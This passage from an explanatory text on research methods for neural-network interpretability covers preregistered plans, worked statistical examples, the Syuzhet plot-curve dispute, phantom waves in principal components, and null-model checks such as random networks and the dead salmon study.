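4. State which results would support the claim, which would refute it, and which would leave it open.
5. Deposit the plan somewhere public that records the date.
6. Run the analysis once, on data that played no part in the exploration. Report every planned result, explain any change, and mark everything else as exploratory.

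The following plan applies this to an invented language model with twelve layers.

| Item | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Claim | At layer 8, one direction separates favourable from unfavourable reviews much better than the same method does in an untrained network |
| Claim not made | That the network uses this direction when it writes |
| Earlier exploration | 500 film reviews at all twelve layers; layer 8 looked best. The plan uses none of these reviews again |
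| Layer | Layer 8 only, with the activation read at the last word |
| Data for finding the direction | 2,000 new film reviews, half of them favourable |
| Data for the test | 1,000 restaurant reviews that nobody has run through the network; half favourable by star rating, 200 with a negated judgement |
| Exclusions | Duplicates and reviews over 400 words, removed and replaced before anyone computes an activation |
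| Method | Subtract the average unfavourable activation from the average favourable one; put the cut-off halfway between them |
| Control | The same steps on a copy of the network with random numbers in place of its trained settings |
| Measure | Percentage of reviews sorted correctly in the trained network, minus the percentage in the control |
| Check on the tools | A coin toss decides whether each review ends with the added word "End" or "Stop". The same steps must tell these apart 95 per cent of the time in both networks, or there is no verdict |
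| Supported if | The whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is above 10 points |
| Refuted if | The whole interval is below 10 points |
| Inconclusive if | The interval includes 10 points |
| Number of tests | One |

Suppose the trained network sorts 86 per cent of the reviews correctly and the control sorts 70 per cent. The difference is 16 points, with an interval of about 12 to 20 if the two results are treated as independent, so the claim is supported under the plan. If the trained network scores 80 per cent instead, the interval is about 6 to 14 and the result is inconclusive. If it scores 75 per cent, the interval is about 1 to 9, which refutes the claim under this plan, although many papers would report it as a significant difference.

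The sample size belongs in the plan because it determines whether the result is likely to be conclusive. With 100 reviews, the interval would extend about 11 points either way, and most results would be inconclusive.

The row for the claim not made may be the most useful. If the result is positive, the researcher can write that training made sentiment easier to read from layer 8. Writing only that "the model represents sentiment" would claim more than the plan tested.

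### Preregistered studies from 2026

Several researchers published preregistered studies of what goes on in language models in 2026, and their predictions failed often.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained small language models and tracked how well they followed particular grammar rules over the course of training. One rule was that the pronoun after "Sue cried because" should be "she". A model trained on web text got 94 per cent of such items right early in training and almost none by the end, although its training text still contained examples of the rule. They proposed that whether a model keeps a rule depends on how often examples of it appear in the training text.

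They registered 42 predictions. Twenty-two passed and twelve failed, so 65 per cent of the scored predictions were right. They left eight unscored because a measuring tool or an edited training text had failed a check that they set beforehand. For seven of the groups of predictions, they had also named a falsifier, a result that would count heavily against the whole group. Two of the seven falsifiers occurred.

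One of these was a close call. They had assumed every model trained on web text would get fewer than half of the items right, but one got 77 per cent.

The other falsifier concerned the paper's main finding. When Li and Sreedhar changed "she" to "he" after girls' names throughout a set of simple stories, models trained on the stories never kept the rule, as predicted. They also predicted that adding examples of the rule to the web text would restore it, but it didn't, even at three times the rate that preserves the rule in the stories. The phrase "asymmetric control" in the paper's subtitle means that a rule is easier to destroy than to restore. Li and Sreedhar were left with this asymmetry after their prediction of recovery failed, and readers know that only because the prediction was on record. They then registered another test, in case some of the examples had come too late in training.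 Adding all the examples before the collapse didn't produce a lasting recovery either.

Most of these predictions were about behaviour. Li and Sreedhar marked their work on individual network components as exploratory, so the score of 22 to 12 does not measure how well interpretability tools predict.

Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, predicted that activations would show more holonomy, for a given area, on planes through two active latents of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B than on planes through one active and one inactive latent. Holonomy is, loosely, how much a small patch of a space twists, measured by how far a pair of arrows has turned after being carried around a small loop. If meaningful directions did show more holonomy, measuring it could help map where a network represents meaning.

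The plan required a difference of at least 25 per cent and allowed four verdicts: corroborated, falsified, inconclusive, and undefined when a fair comparison wasn't possible. Richards measured three kinds of plane at 390 points. Planes through two active latents had about a quarter less holonomy, although the prediction was that they would have more. On a logarithmic scale the difference was −0.294 (95 per cent interval −0.440 to −0.149), whereas a 25 per cent increase would have been +0.223. A second prediction, that holonomy rises with the size of the activation within the plane, also failed. A third, about the order of the three kinds of plane, was undefined because random planes overlapped too little in size with the others.

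Richards had revised the plan once, before seeing any of the experiment's data. The variance used to choose the sample size came from a different place in the network than the one the autoencoder was trained on, so Richards estimated it again from data points set aside for the purpose and froze the plan a second time.

The original prediction clearly failed, but the evidence for a reversal is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. Richards calls the reduction material, yet the interval includes −0.223, the threshold of the same size in the other direction. If someone had registered the opposite prediction under the same rule, the result would have been inconclusive.

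Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked whether language models work out intermediate values that they never write down, such as the 60 in 30 + 30 − 13. A test's result could be unclear, and a test could not be scored if a check on it failed. In one early study, the check was whether a probe could read a digit that appeared in the question itself. The probe scored 40.8 per cent, exactly what it would have scored by always guessing the most common digit. Without that check, the probe's failure to find intermediate values might have been mistaken for evidence that the network had none. Shalev Merin then compared prompts that differed in a single digit and found that the activations did contain the digit, but in a form that an ordinary probe could hardly read.

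A later test changed the operation in the question. If a network has added two numbers, then changing "gave her" to "took" should replace their sum with their difference in its activations. The registered version of this test gave a positive result for Ouro-1.4B, a small model that runs its layers up to four times, but then failed on a case where the answer was known. Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, was one step away from writing a value that was nearly always correct, and the test didn't detect that the model had computed it. Probes at that position could read even arbitrary functions of the two numbers almost perfectly, so their accuracy couldn't show which function the model had computed. Shalev Merin designed a new version, set its threshold on 420 simulated data sets with no computed value in them, and tried it on fresh controls before returning to Ouro. The result for Ouro was still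 positive, although the value accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variance that remained after removing simpler explanations.

Some steps were less careful. One of the fresh controls could not be scored because the model got 78 per cent of its sums right and the plan required 80. Shalev Merin replaced it with another model after seeing this. In an earlier pair of studies, the first scored 0.118 against a threshold of 0.15. Shalev Merin then set the threshold for the second at 0.025, and the second passed. Both count as preregistered, so a reader could not tell from that label alone that the second result deserves less weight. An appendix makes this possible by giving the status of every analysis, from registered to after the fact.

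We can't infer how often claims about networks fail in general from three studies whose researchers chose to register them. But each study contains a failure that the researchers could have left out, or presented as what they had expected, if they hadn't registered it.

### When the date on a plan proves little

All three studies kept their plans in version-control repositories, which record each change to a set of files. Shalev Merin's repository was private at the time, but a public copy now lists when each plan reached GitHub, the hosting company. All but two plans arrived before the corresponding run, but five studies have no record of when their first run took place.

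Whoever saves a change can set its date, so a date in a private repository proves little to a reader who doesn't already trust the author. A hosting company's record is better evidence. But a researcher could still write twenty private plans, carry them all out and publish the one that worked, and the chance of at least one false positive would again be 64 per cent. A public registry would show the other nineteen plans. Shalev Merin's appendix reports so many failures that it is hard to believe any were hidden, but a reader has to infer that.

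A dated plan is also weaker evidence in research on networks than in a drug trial. A trial's data don't exist until patients have taken the drug, whereas a public model and a public collection of reviews already exist. An analysis of them may take minutes, so somebody could run it, write the plan and run it again. As a precaution, Li and Sreedhar trained 18 extra models, left them unexamined and put two predictions about them on record. An even stronger precaution is to test the claim on a model that didn't exist when the researcher wrote the plan. Thomas and colleagues did this with the first suitable model released afterwards, according to Xu and Chen's *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026).

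Xu and Chen ran four preregistered studies of harnesses, meaning the prompts, token limits and other machinery around a language model. They deposited the plan for the fourth study with the Open Science Framework but failed to record certain file fingerprints before the first call to the model in the replication stage. They therefore reported all of that study's results as descriptive, not as tests of their hypotheses.

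### The case for looking first

Some researchers think interpretability is too young for this much procedure. Olah and Jermyn argued in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Anthropic, March 2024) that a new field first has to find out which hypotheses are worth testing. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear reactions, and testing the listed explanations carefully would not have revealed the right one.

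Olah and Jermyn also distrust single numbers. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points with the same averages, spread and correlation that look completely different on a graph. A researcher may define a measure, say that it stands for some property, and then measure it very precisely, even though it may not track the property at all. Olah and Jermyn call this "Cargo-Cult Science". In one of their own projects on dictionaries of latents, the summary numbers for a new training method looked promising until somebody inspected the latents.

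Olah and Jermyn propose replacing statistical significance with the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a product of the instrument. Robert Hooke's discovery of cells through a microscope would have stood even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things and never mentioned them. Olah and Jermyn think some patterns inside image-recognition networks are equally striking.

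This is a good answer to the problem of multiple testing, because even twenty thousand looks will not produce Hooke's drawing by accident. It is a weaker answer to projection, because detail can come from somewhere other than the network. Fish's students produced a very detailed reading of a list of surnames. Olah and Jermyn accept the general point and give the example of saliency maps, pictures that are supposed to show which parts of an image a network relied on. Some of these maps look highly structured mainly because the original image was. Olah and Jermyn also admit that it is "exceedingly easy" to fool oneself with qualitative work. Twenty texts that all express approval have plenty of structure, but it is in the texts, and the label "sentiment" adds an interpretation to it.

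When researchers are free to explore without agreed tests, they also tend to follow fashion. Well-known groups get a hearing whatever they publish, while an outsider with a better idea has to defend every assumption without a result that others must take seriously. A field can also stay exploratory for a very long time. Noam Chomsky presented his "minimalist program" for linguistics as a program, not a theory, in 1995, and it is still a program. Shared tests can narrow researchers' attention, as Olah and Jermyn fear, but a small group can build a new test in a few months and drop it when it starts to give misleading results.

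The two sides disagree more about how the field should spend its time than about any particular claim. Olah and Jermyn themselves say that a hypothesis being tested for significance should hopefully be preregistered. Lange and colleagues consider exploration and confirmation equally necessary and object only to presenting one as the other. A researcher can browse latents for a month, become convinced that one of them follows sentiment, and only then write a plan to test it. Until someone has carried out that plan, the researcher should say only that the latent appears to follow sentiment.

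### What a plan made in advance cannot fix

Olah and Jermyn's worry about bad measures applies to preregistered measures too. Li and Sreedhar preregistered a way of counting how often a text supports each rule, and predicted that the rules with the least support relative to their competitors would collapse. The prediction failed. They then found that on web text the counter matched none of the girls' names, because it could only match names that the model's vocabulary treats as a single unit. Some of the ratios that decided the result were based on as few as five cases. The failed prediction is therefore weak evidence against the theory. A simpler count fits the theory better, but they tried it after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

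As far as anyone knows, Richards measured the right quantity, but the design couldn't isolate what caused the difference. The planes through two active latents used the most strongly active pair available, so they differed from the comparison planes in strength as well as in meaning. The comparison planes also contained one active latent each, which makes them a poor example of planes without meaning. Later checks found that distortion in the measuring procedure accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the difference. Richards acknowledges these problems, and filing the plan a year earlier would not have fixed them.

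Errors in the software survive as well. Xu and Chen began with a program that had been sending a language model the correct answers along with the questions. Repeating the experiment with the same program could not have revealed the error, because every call in the repeat also included the answers. They later introduced known defects into a similar setup, one at a time, and repeating the experiment reproduced the false result in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate.

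A confirmed prediction may also hold only where the researchers tested it. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied when separately trained networks come to represent the same things in similar ways. Their preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions in two simple mathematical models, but several of those predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the theory's assumptions.

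Most seriously, a claim can pass a preregistered test and still be projection. Suppose the analyst with the farmer's letters registers the rain probe, predicts at least 90 per cent accuracy on further letters from the same two boxes, and gets 93. The prediction could have failed, and the analyst has hidden nothing, but the probe may still be detecting the month rather than rain.

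## Checking whether the method makes the pattern

Some methods produce a meaningful-looking shape from any data. Researchers can expose such a method by running it on data that can't contain the shape, but not by registering a plan in advance. In 2015, literary scholars argued publicly about a method of this kind, used by a program that graphed the plots of novels.

### How Syuzhet turned sentences into a curve

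Matthew Jockers, a literary scholar in Nebraska, released the program, Syuzhet, in February 2015. He took the idea from the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, who drew stories on a chalkboard as curves of good and ill fortune and thought computers could do the same. Syuzhet used sentiment to represent fortune. It split a novel into sentences, gave each a positive or negative score, and smoothed the scores into a curve Jockers called the novel's "foundation shape", as Annie Swafford explained in *Problems with the Syuzhet Package*.

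The smoothing caused most of the trouble. Jockers wanted to compare novels of different lengths. He rejected the obvious method of cutting every book into a hundred equal pieces, because the pieces of a long book contain so many positive and negative words that they average out close to neutral. On a physicist's advice he used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of numbers as a sum of waves:

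1. Work out how much of each wave the scores contain. The slowest wave completes one cycle over the whole book, the next completes two, and so on.
2. Discard all but the slowest waves. Engineers call this a low-pass filter. By default Syuzhet kept three components, the average level and the two slowest waves.
3. Add up what remains and read off the total at 100 evenly spaced points.

Every novel then has 100 numbers, and the distance between two novels measures how much their curves differ. In *The Rest of the Story*, Jockers (2015) grouped 41,383 novels this way and reported six or possibly seven basic plots. At the coarsest level, 46 per cent of the novels were closer to "man in hole" (things get worse, then better) and 54 per cent to "man on hill".

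Suppose a book has only eight sentences, and a coin toss decides whether each one scores +1 or −1. For simplicity, the filter keeps only the average, which is zero here, and the slowest wave, whose heights are 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0 and 0.71. To find how much of this wave the scores contain, we multiply each score by the wave's height at the same point, add the results and divide by four, which gives 0.71. The same calculation gives zero for a copy of the wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The table shows the result for this book and for a second book whose sentences grow steadily happier.

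| Sentence | Coin tosses | After the filter | Steady rise | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.7 | −7 | −2.0 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.5 | −5 | −4.8 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.0 | −3 | −4.8 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −2.0 |
| 5 | +1 | −0.7 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 6 | −1 | −0.5 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 7 | −1 | 0.0 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 8 | +1 | 0.5 | 7 | 2.0 |

The filter turns the coin tosses into a "man in a hole" story, a fall followed by a rise. The lowest point is at sentence 5, even though that sentence scored +1. Other tosses would move the dip or change its depth, but this filter can only return a single smooth wave or, in a few cases, a flat line. The wave accounts for 25 per cent of the variance in these tosses. The average for random scores of this length is 29 per cent, so the fit is no better than chance.

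The filter turns the steady rise into a fall, a climb and another fall. A wave that completes a whole number of cycles has to end where it began, so the filter in effect treats sentence 8 as the neighbour of sentence 1. The slow waves can't jump from 7 back to −7, so they bend both ends of the curve towards each other.

### Swafford's tests and Jockers's replies

Swafford tested the filter on James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. She set the sentiment scores for the last third of the novel to zero, and the curve hardly changed. She then set all the scores to zero except those for a few sentences in the exact middle, and the curve still looked much like the original, with a peak of positive sentiment on each side of the dip.

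Arithmetic alone produces those humps. Suppose the scores are seven zeros and a single −8 in fifth place. Keeping only the average and the two slowest waves, as Syuzhet did, gives −1, 0.4, 1, −2.4, −5, −2.4, 1, 0.4. The result is positive a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, even though none of the original scores is. Engineers call this ringing, and it happens because a few slow waves can't make a narrow dip without overshooting on both sides.

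Jockers had a good answer to the first test. The last third of *Portrait* was already close to neutral, with an average score of −0.05, so setting it to zero changed little. When he set it to 3 instead, the curve changed a lot, and when he neutralized the middle third, the hole disappeared, so the curve does depend on the book to some extent. His answer to the second test was weaker. He agreed that the humps were "phantom" but thought the curve "not a bad approximation", since a neutral passage is happier than a miserable one. He also showed that keeping 100 components removes the humps. He had chosen three after trial and error because he wanted a simple base form and larger numbers made the plots more complicated. But if he chose the setting to give simple shapes, getting them is not evidence that novels have simple shapes.

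In an earlier reply, Jockers had kept 100 components and smoothed *Portrait* by a different method, and the hole was still there. That supports his reading of *Portrait*, but not the six plots, which rest on thousands of other novels. He thought the real test was whether the curves matched books he knew, and he had read *Portrait* twenty times, but he conceded that confirmation bias was possible. He could have reduced it by asking people who knew the book to pick its curve out from those of nine other novels.

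Jockers had also checked the number of plots by repeatedly drawing random halves of the collection. Six came out best about 90 per cent of the time. This makes it less likely that the result was an accident of sampling, but it doesn't rule out that the filter produced it, because he filtered every novel in the same way.

In *Commodius vici of recirculation*, Schmidt (2015) applied Jockers's Fourier filter to a straight line from −5 to 5 and got a wavy curve. He also tried it on State of the Union addresses since 1960. With an ordinary smoother, the addresses could end happier or sadder than they began, but with the Fourier filter they ended almost where they started. Schmidt noticed that all six of Jockers's plots also begin and end at about the same emotional level, which rules out a rags-to-riches story. Jockers then tried the filter on *Madame Bovary*, which ends badly, and the curve turned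 upwards at the end. This problem at the ends persuaded him to give up the filter on 6 April 2015, about five weeks after Swafford's first post.

The next version added zeros around the scores to keep the two ends apart. In April 2016 Jockers added a discrete cosine transform, which in effect follows the scores with their mirror image, so the end of the book joins its own reflection instead of the beginning. Keeping the average and one cosine component turns the steady rise in the table into −6.3, −5.4, −3.6, −1.3, 1.3, 3.6, 5.4, 6.3, which still rises throughout. The manual, Jockers's *Package 'syuzhet'*, now recommends this version and keeps the old function only for legacy use. The new transform fixes the ends, but it still turns coin tosses into a smooth curve. Jockers checked it by asking novelists whether the curves of their own books seemed right. They always said yes, but nobody seems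 to have shown them a wrong curve to see whether they would reject it.

It is less clear how badly the old filter distorted real novels. Swafford (2016) wrote in *Messy Data and Faulty Tools* that in extreme cases it could show an emotional high where the novel had a low. Underwood (2015) found in *Why it's hard for syuzhet to be right or wrong yet* that he needed quite extreme outliers to break it. He guessed that the filter would be useful only to someone who already had strong reason to think plots rise and fall at a particular wavelength.

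### Waves from data that don't oscillate

In 2016 a team led by Andrew Reagan also found six basic shapes, using singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis (PCA), instead of a Fourier transform. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) defines the first principal component as the direction of length 1 that captures the most variance in the data. Each later component captures the most remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. When each data point is a whole book's series of scores, each direction is a curve.

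Reagan's team got waves from this method, although nothing in it specifies waves. Enderle, in *A Plot of Brownian Noise*, then got almost the same curves from random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Grouping 2,000 random walks by similarity gave seven clusters of 173 to 483 walks each at the cut-off Enderle used, and the clusters' average shapes resembled the published plots.

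A walk of three steps is enough to show why. Each step is +1 or −1 at random, and we record the position after each one. The principal components are:

- (0.33, 0.59, 0.74), with 84 per cent of the variance
- (0.74, 0.33, −0.59), with 11 per cent
- (0.59, −0.74, 0.33), with 5 per cent

Neighbouring positions in a walk share most of their steps, so they tend to be high or low together, and the first component captures that. The second has to be at right angles to the first, so it needs both positive and negative numbers. It changes sign only once because neighbours rarely differ much, and the third changes sign twice. Longer walks add more points to each component, and the components become sine waves of increasing frequency, although no walk oscillates.

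In *Phantom Oscillations in Principal Component Analysis* (2023), the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn proved more generally that either of two common properties can produce wave-like components: smoothness, meaning that nearby values are similar, and a pattern that occurs earlier in some recordings than in others. Shinn also showed that ordinary cross-validation, which checks a finding on held-out data, does not detect the problem, because the held-out data are smooth too and contain the same waves. The same problem could arise when a language model's activations are recorded word by word. Activations that change gradually through a text would give wave-like components whether or not the model tracks anything periodic.

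Reagan's team compared the books with versions whose words had been shuffled. Schmidt (2016), in *Plot arceology 2016*, called this a very weak test, like claiming to predict the stock market because prices are more regular than random digits. Shuffling removes the smoothness along with the plot, so a random walk, which is smooth but has no plot, is a better comparison.

Smoothing random scores can also produce wave-like components. Without smoothing, the components look like static. When Enderle averaged random scores over a window a fifth as long as the series, the first six components were neat waves, but the next six looked different from the published ones. With a window half as long as the series, the results were almost the same as for random walks. Reagan's team used a window of 10,000 words but didn't report the average length of the books. Enderle thought their results deserved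 no weight if the average was 20,000 words, and might be weak evidence of a random walk if it was 50,000 or more.

Enderle then checked that the method could find fixed plots if they existed. Adding one of three invented shapes to each random walk made no obvious difference to how the walks looked, but the components were visibly no longer clean sine waves. The clean waves in the published results are therefore evidence against a small set of fixed plots, unless those plots happen to be sine waves. Schmidt also checked 50 of the texts at random and found that 18 were non-fiction and 12 were collections or other volumes with several works. That weakens both the original finding and Enderle's argument from it, because results from the wrong books are weak evidence about the plots of novels.

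Enderle's work partly supports Jockers's filter. If sentiment in novels behaves like a random walk, then sine waves are the most accurate simple summary of it, and a perfectly flat last third like Swafford's almost never occurs. But then the waves fit because sentiment is unpredictable, and there are no basic plots to reveal.

### Simplices and right angles

A similar dispute about language models concerns the angles between vectors. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the vectors that a model stores for the words in its vocabulary and uses to choose the next word. They rescaled the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction, then estimated a vector for each of more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a hierarchical database of words.

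They reported two patterns. The first is that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal". They had a theoretical reason to expect this, since making a model favour mammals over other animals shouldn't change how much it favours animals over everything else. The second is that categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile form the corners of a simplex, a shape like a triangle or tetrahedron in which no corner lies in the flat space through the others.

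Random vectors easily produce both patterns. The cosine of the angle between two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and it is 0 when the vectors are at right angles. If the vectors are random, about half of these products are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The typical size of the cosine is 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. That is 0.32 in 10 dimensions, 0.1 in 100 and 0.022 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, one of the models in the study. In that model's space, 95 per cent of random pairs are between 87.5 and 92.5 degrees apart. Among all 404,550 pairs of 900 random vectors, even the pair furthest from a right angle would typically be only about 6 degrees off.

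The rescaling has a similar effect on real words. Once a vocabulary varies equally in all 2,048 directions, the typical product of two word vectors is only about 0.022 times their average squared length, whatever the model has learned.

The simplex is even easier to get by chance. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and random points in a space of thousands of dimensions essentially never do. They will also be nearly the same distance apart, so the tetrahedron will look regular.

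But two unrelated random vectors don't reproduce the pattern for "animal" and "mammal". If both have length 1, the angle between the first and the step to the second is 135 degrees. The right angle can instead come from the way the word lists overlap. Suppose 100 words have random vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and the vector for a category is the average of its words. The average of all 100 has a squared length of 1/100. Its dot product with the average of any 20 of them is 20 × 1/100 × 1/20, which is also 1/100. The difference between these two numbers is zero, so the step from the large category to the small one is at exactly a right angle to the large category's vector. This is true for any 20 words from the list, whether or not they are all mammals.

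*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, found right angles and simplices for categories made of unrelated words as well as for real ones. A follow-up, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, also found them with randomized vectors and concluded that both patterns follow trivially from the high dimension of the space. The right angles and simplices are therefore very weak evidence on their own about how a model organizes animals.

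Park and colleagues report better evidence in the same paper. They estimated each concept's vector from some of its words and found that the words they had left out lay much further along that direction than random words did. Random vectors would fail this test. In the example with 100 words, if we scale the component of each word used in the average to 1, a new random word would have a component of about 0, give or take 0.2. So the model does seem to store animal words in a way that generalizes to other animal words, which is a weaker claim than the one about hierarchies.

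Using separate words for each estimate would also test whether the right angles come from the method. If we estimate "animal" from 100 words and "mammal" from 20 others, the estimates no longer overlap, and random vectors give an angle of about 114 degrees between the "animal" vector and the vector from "animal" to "mammal". If the mammal words really do share what the animal words have in common, the angle should stay close to 90 degrees, provided that the averages aren't too noisy.

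### Concepts in pure noise

Researchers can also use noise as input to the network. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2025) gave trained networks increasingly unstructured input and used sparse autoencoders to see which concepts became active. The number of active concepts grew as the input became less structured. Even pure noise activated a wide variety of meaningful concepts, and steering with them changed the networks' output in the expected way.

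The concepts here may come from the network rather than the autoencoder. The coin tosses went straight into the method, but this noise first passed through a trained network. Training may have left the network with a tendency to represent static as something familiar, much as people see faces in clouds. If so, the projection happens in the network, and a researcher who reports it has discovered something about the network. Suresh and colleagues take roughly this view, and they found that patterns of active concepts could predict when a model would hallucinate, that is, produce content its input doesn't support.

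The steering result supports them, because it shows that the directions have effects inside the network. It doesn't show that noise activated those directions for the reason their labels suggest. A latent is active whenever its weighted sum is above zero, so an unusual activation could set off many latents by being large or far from the training data. One way to check is to feed random vectors directly to the autoencoder, matching their average and their spread in every direction to those of the activations that noise produced. Latents that respond equally to the random vectors reveal little about what the network did with the noise beyond that average and spread. Latents that respond only to the real activations are better candidates for structure that the network added.

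Either way, the result counts against a label. If a "dog" latent is active on static, a researcher can't infer from its activity that the picture contains a dog, even if the latent makes the network behave as though it did.

### What to feed the method

A researcher can choose artificial data to suit the claim being tested. The data should lack the claimed structure but keep as much as possible of everything else.

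| Feed the method | What this removes | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors in place of activations | Anything the network computed | The number of dimensions, the average and the spread in each direction |
| Random walks in place of an ordered series | Any fixed shape or rhythm | The similarity of neighbouring values |
| Shuffled labels | The link between activations and the concept | The activations themselves and the size of each category |
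| Nonsense categories | Shared meaning | The number of words, how common they are and which lists contain which |
| Noise as input to the trained network | Anything in the input to represent | The network and the whole analysis |

The last row answers a different question from the others. A pattern that survives it may come from the network, so the researcher needs the random vectors in the first row to find out whether the method would have produced it anyway. (Running the analysis on a network with random settings is a further check, with problems of its own.)

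One artificial data set isn't enough, because random results vary. Suppose a researcher claims that the words for emotions form an unusually regular simplex, and measures how much its sides differ in length. The researcher should build 199 nonsense categories of the same size, put each through every step of the analysis, including the rescaling and any choice of layer, and rank the real category among them. If the real category is the most regular of the 200, the chance of that happening without any real structure is 1 in 200. If it ranks 80th, the method produces that much regularity on its own. The researcher should also plant a known shape in some of the random data, as Enderle did, because a method that misses it there would also miss it in the real category.

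Only the part of a result that the method doesn't also produce on the artificial data can count as evidence about the network. If emotion words score 0.9 on a measure and nonsense categories average 0.85, only the difference of 0.05 needs explaining.

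## Running the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing

The plan for the sentiment claim included a control, which was a copy of the network with random numbers in place of its trained settings. This copy is a null model, a system built to lack the property being claimed. The researcher repeats the analysis on it, and if the analysis finds an equally good sentiment direction in both networks, the result is not evidence that training produced that direction.

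A dead salmon in a brain scanner also served as a null model. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) tested 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, for a difference between periods when the salmon was shown photographs and periods of rest. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.001, 16 voxels passed, and some formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. Noise alone should produce about 8 false positives in that many tests, and they tend to come in groups because the analysis blurs neighbouring voxels together. No voxel passed under either of two standard corrections for multiple testing, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

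The salmon couldn't have been thinking about the photographs, so a positive result was enough to show that the analysis was flawed, without anyone having to find the flaw first.

A random network is a less thorough control than the dead salmon, because every word of a review changes the network's activations, while the photographs had no effect on the salmon's brain. An analysis can therefore succeed on a random network either by chance, as it did on the salmon, or because the text itself contains the answer. Correcting for multiple tests addresses only the first possibility.

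### Saliency maps that barely depended on the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this check well known in machine learning. Saliency maps are meant to show what a network relied on in an image. Adebayo and colleagues tested them by replacing the weights (the trained settings) of an image-recognition network with random ones, block by block, starting from the output, and making the maps again at each stage.

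Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change even when the whole network was random. Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, did change. Another test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, although the digits no longer had anything to do with the labels. An edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

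Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, which can mislead. Suppose an image has four pixels, (0, 9, 8, 0), and the trained network's gradient is (2, 1, −1, 3). The map is then (0, 9, −8, 0). A random network with the gradient (−1, −2, 1, 2) gives (0, −18, 8, 0). The signs have flipped, but someone who looks only at brightness sees the same two pixels lit up in both maps. Adebayo and colleagues found this with real images. The outline of a bird was still visible after they randomized many blocks of the network, while the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once.

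The choice of images also affects the result, because a comparison with a random network is only informative on inputs where the two networks should give different results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, giving clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In a picture of a single bird, there is little else for a map to highlight, so the two networks' maps may look alike.

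### Sentiment in a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the salmon result with the language model BERT. The paper gives BERT random weights, runs 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averages the activations over each sentence. One analysis correlates the principal components of each layer's activations with whether the review was favourable, and some of the correlations are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The other trains a probe at each layer to predict whether the review was favourable, and the probes do better than chance on sentences they weren't trained on.

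A multiple-testing correction should remove the correlations. With 300 sentences, any correlation above about 0.11 passes at the 5 per cent level. An analyst who checks ten components in each of 12 layers runs 120 tests, of which about six will pass by chance. A Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to about 0.20. The paper left its correlations uncorrected to imitate the original study.

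The probe's success survives the correction because it probably isn't due to chance. Suppose a random network gives "awful" the vector (1, −2), "great" (−1, 1), "film" (2, 1) and "plot" (0, 2), and averages the words of a phrase. Then "awful film" becomes (1.5, −0.5) and "great film" becomes (0.5, 1). A probe trained on these two phrases might learn to multiply the first number by −2 and the second by 3, then add the results, which gives −4.5 and 2. For the new phrases "awful plot" and "great plot" it gives −1 and 5.5, so a cut-off at zero sorts all four correctly. The random vectors contain no link between "awful" and disapproval. The probe learned that link from the labels, and the network only had to keep the words distinguishable.

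### Ranking the trained network among random ones

Since guessing is too low a bar, *The Dead Salmons* proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones:

1. Choose one number that measures the finding, such as the percentage of reviews a probe sorts correctly.
2. Compute it for the trained network.
3. Build B null models, and repeat the whole analysis on each, including the training of the probe and any choice of layer.
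4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained network, and call that number k.
5. Compute p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

When the null models come from shuffling the labels, this is the standard permutation test, and the same formula works for random networks. The added 1 counts the trained network as one of the group. If it were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 20 null models there are 21 places, so it would come first by chance one time in 21, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. If one null model matches or beats the trained network, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

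Testing more layers or latents separately requires more null models. Someone who tests 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value below 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks as null models. For the 73,728 latents of a large dictionary, it takes about 1.5 million. Comparing the best layer or latent in the trained network with the best one in each null model is a single test, so 20 null models are enough.

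The plan for the sentiment claim had only one control network, so a p-value based on it couldn't be below 1/2. The plan's confidence interval covered chance differences between reviews, but not between random networks. Twenty control networks would have fixed this.

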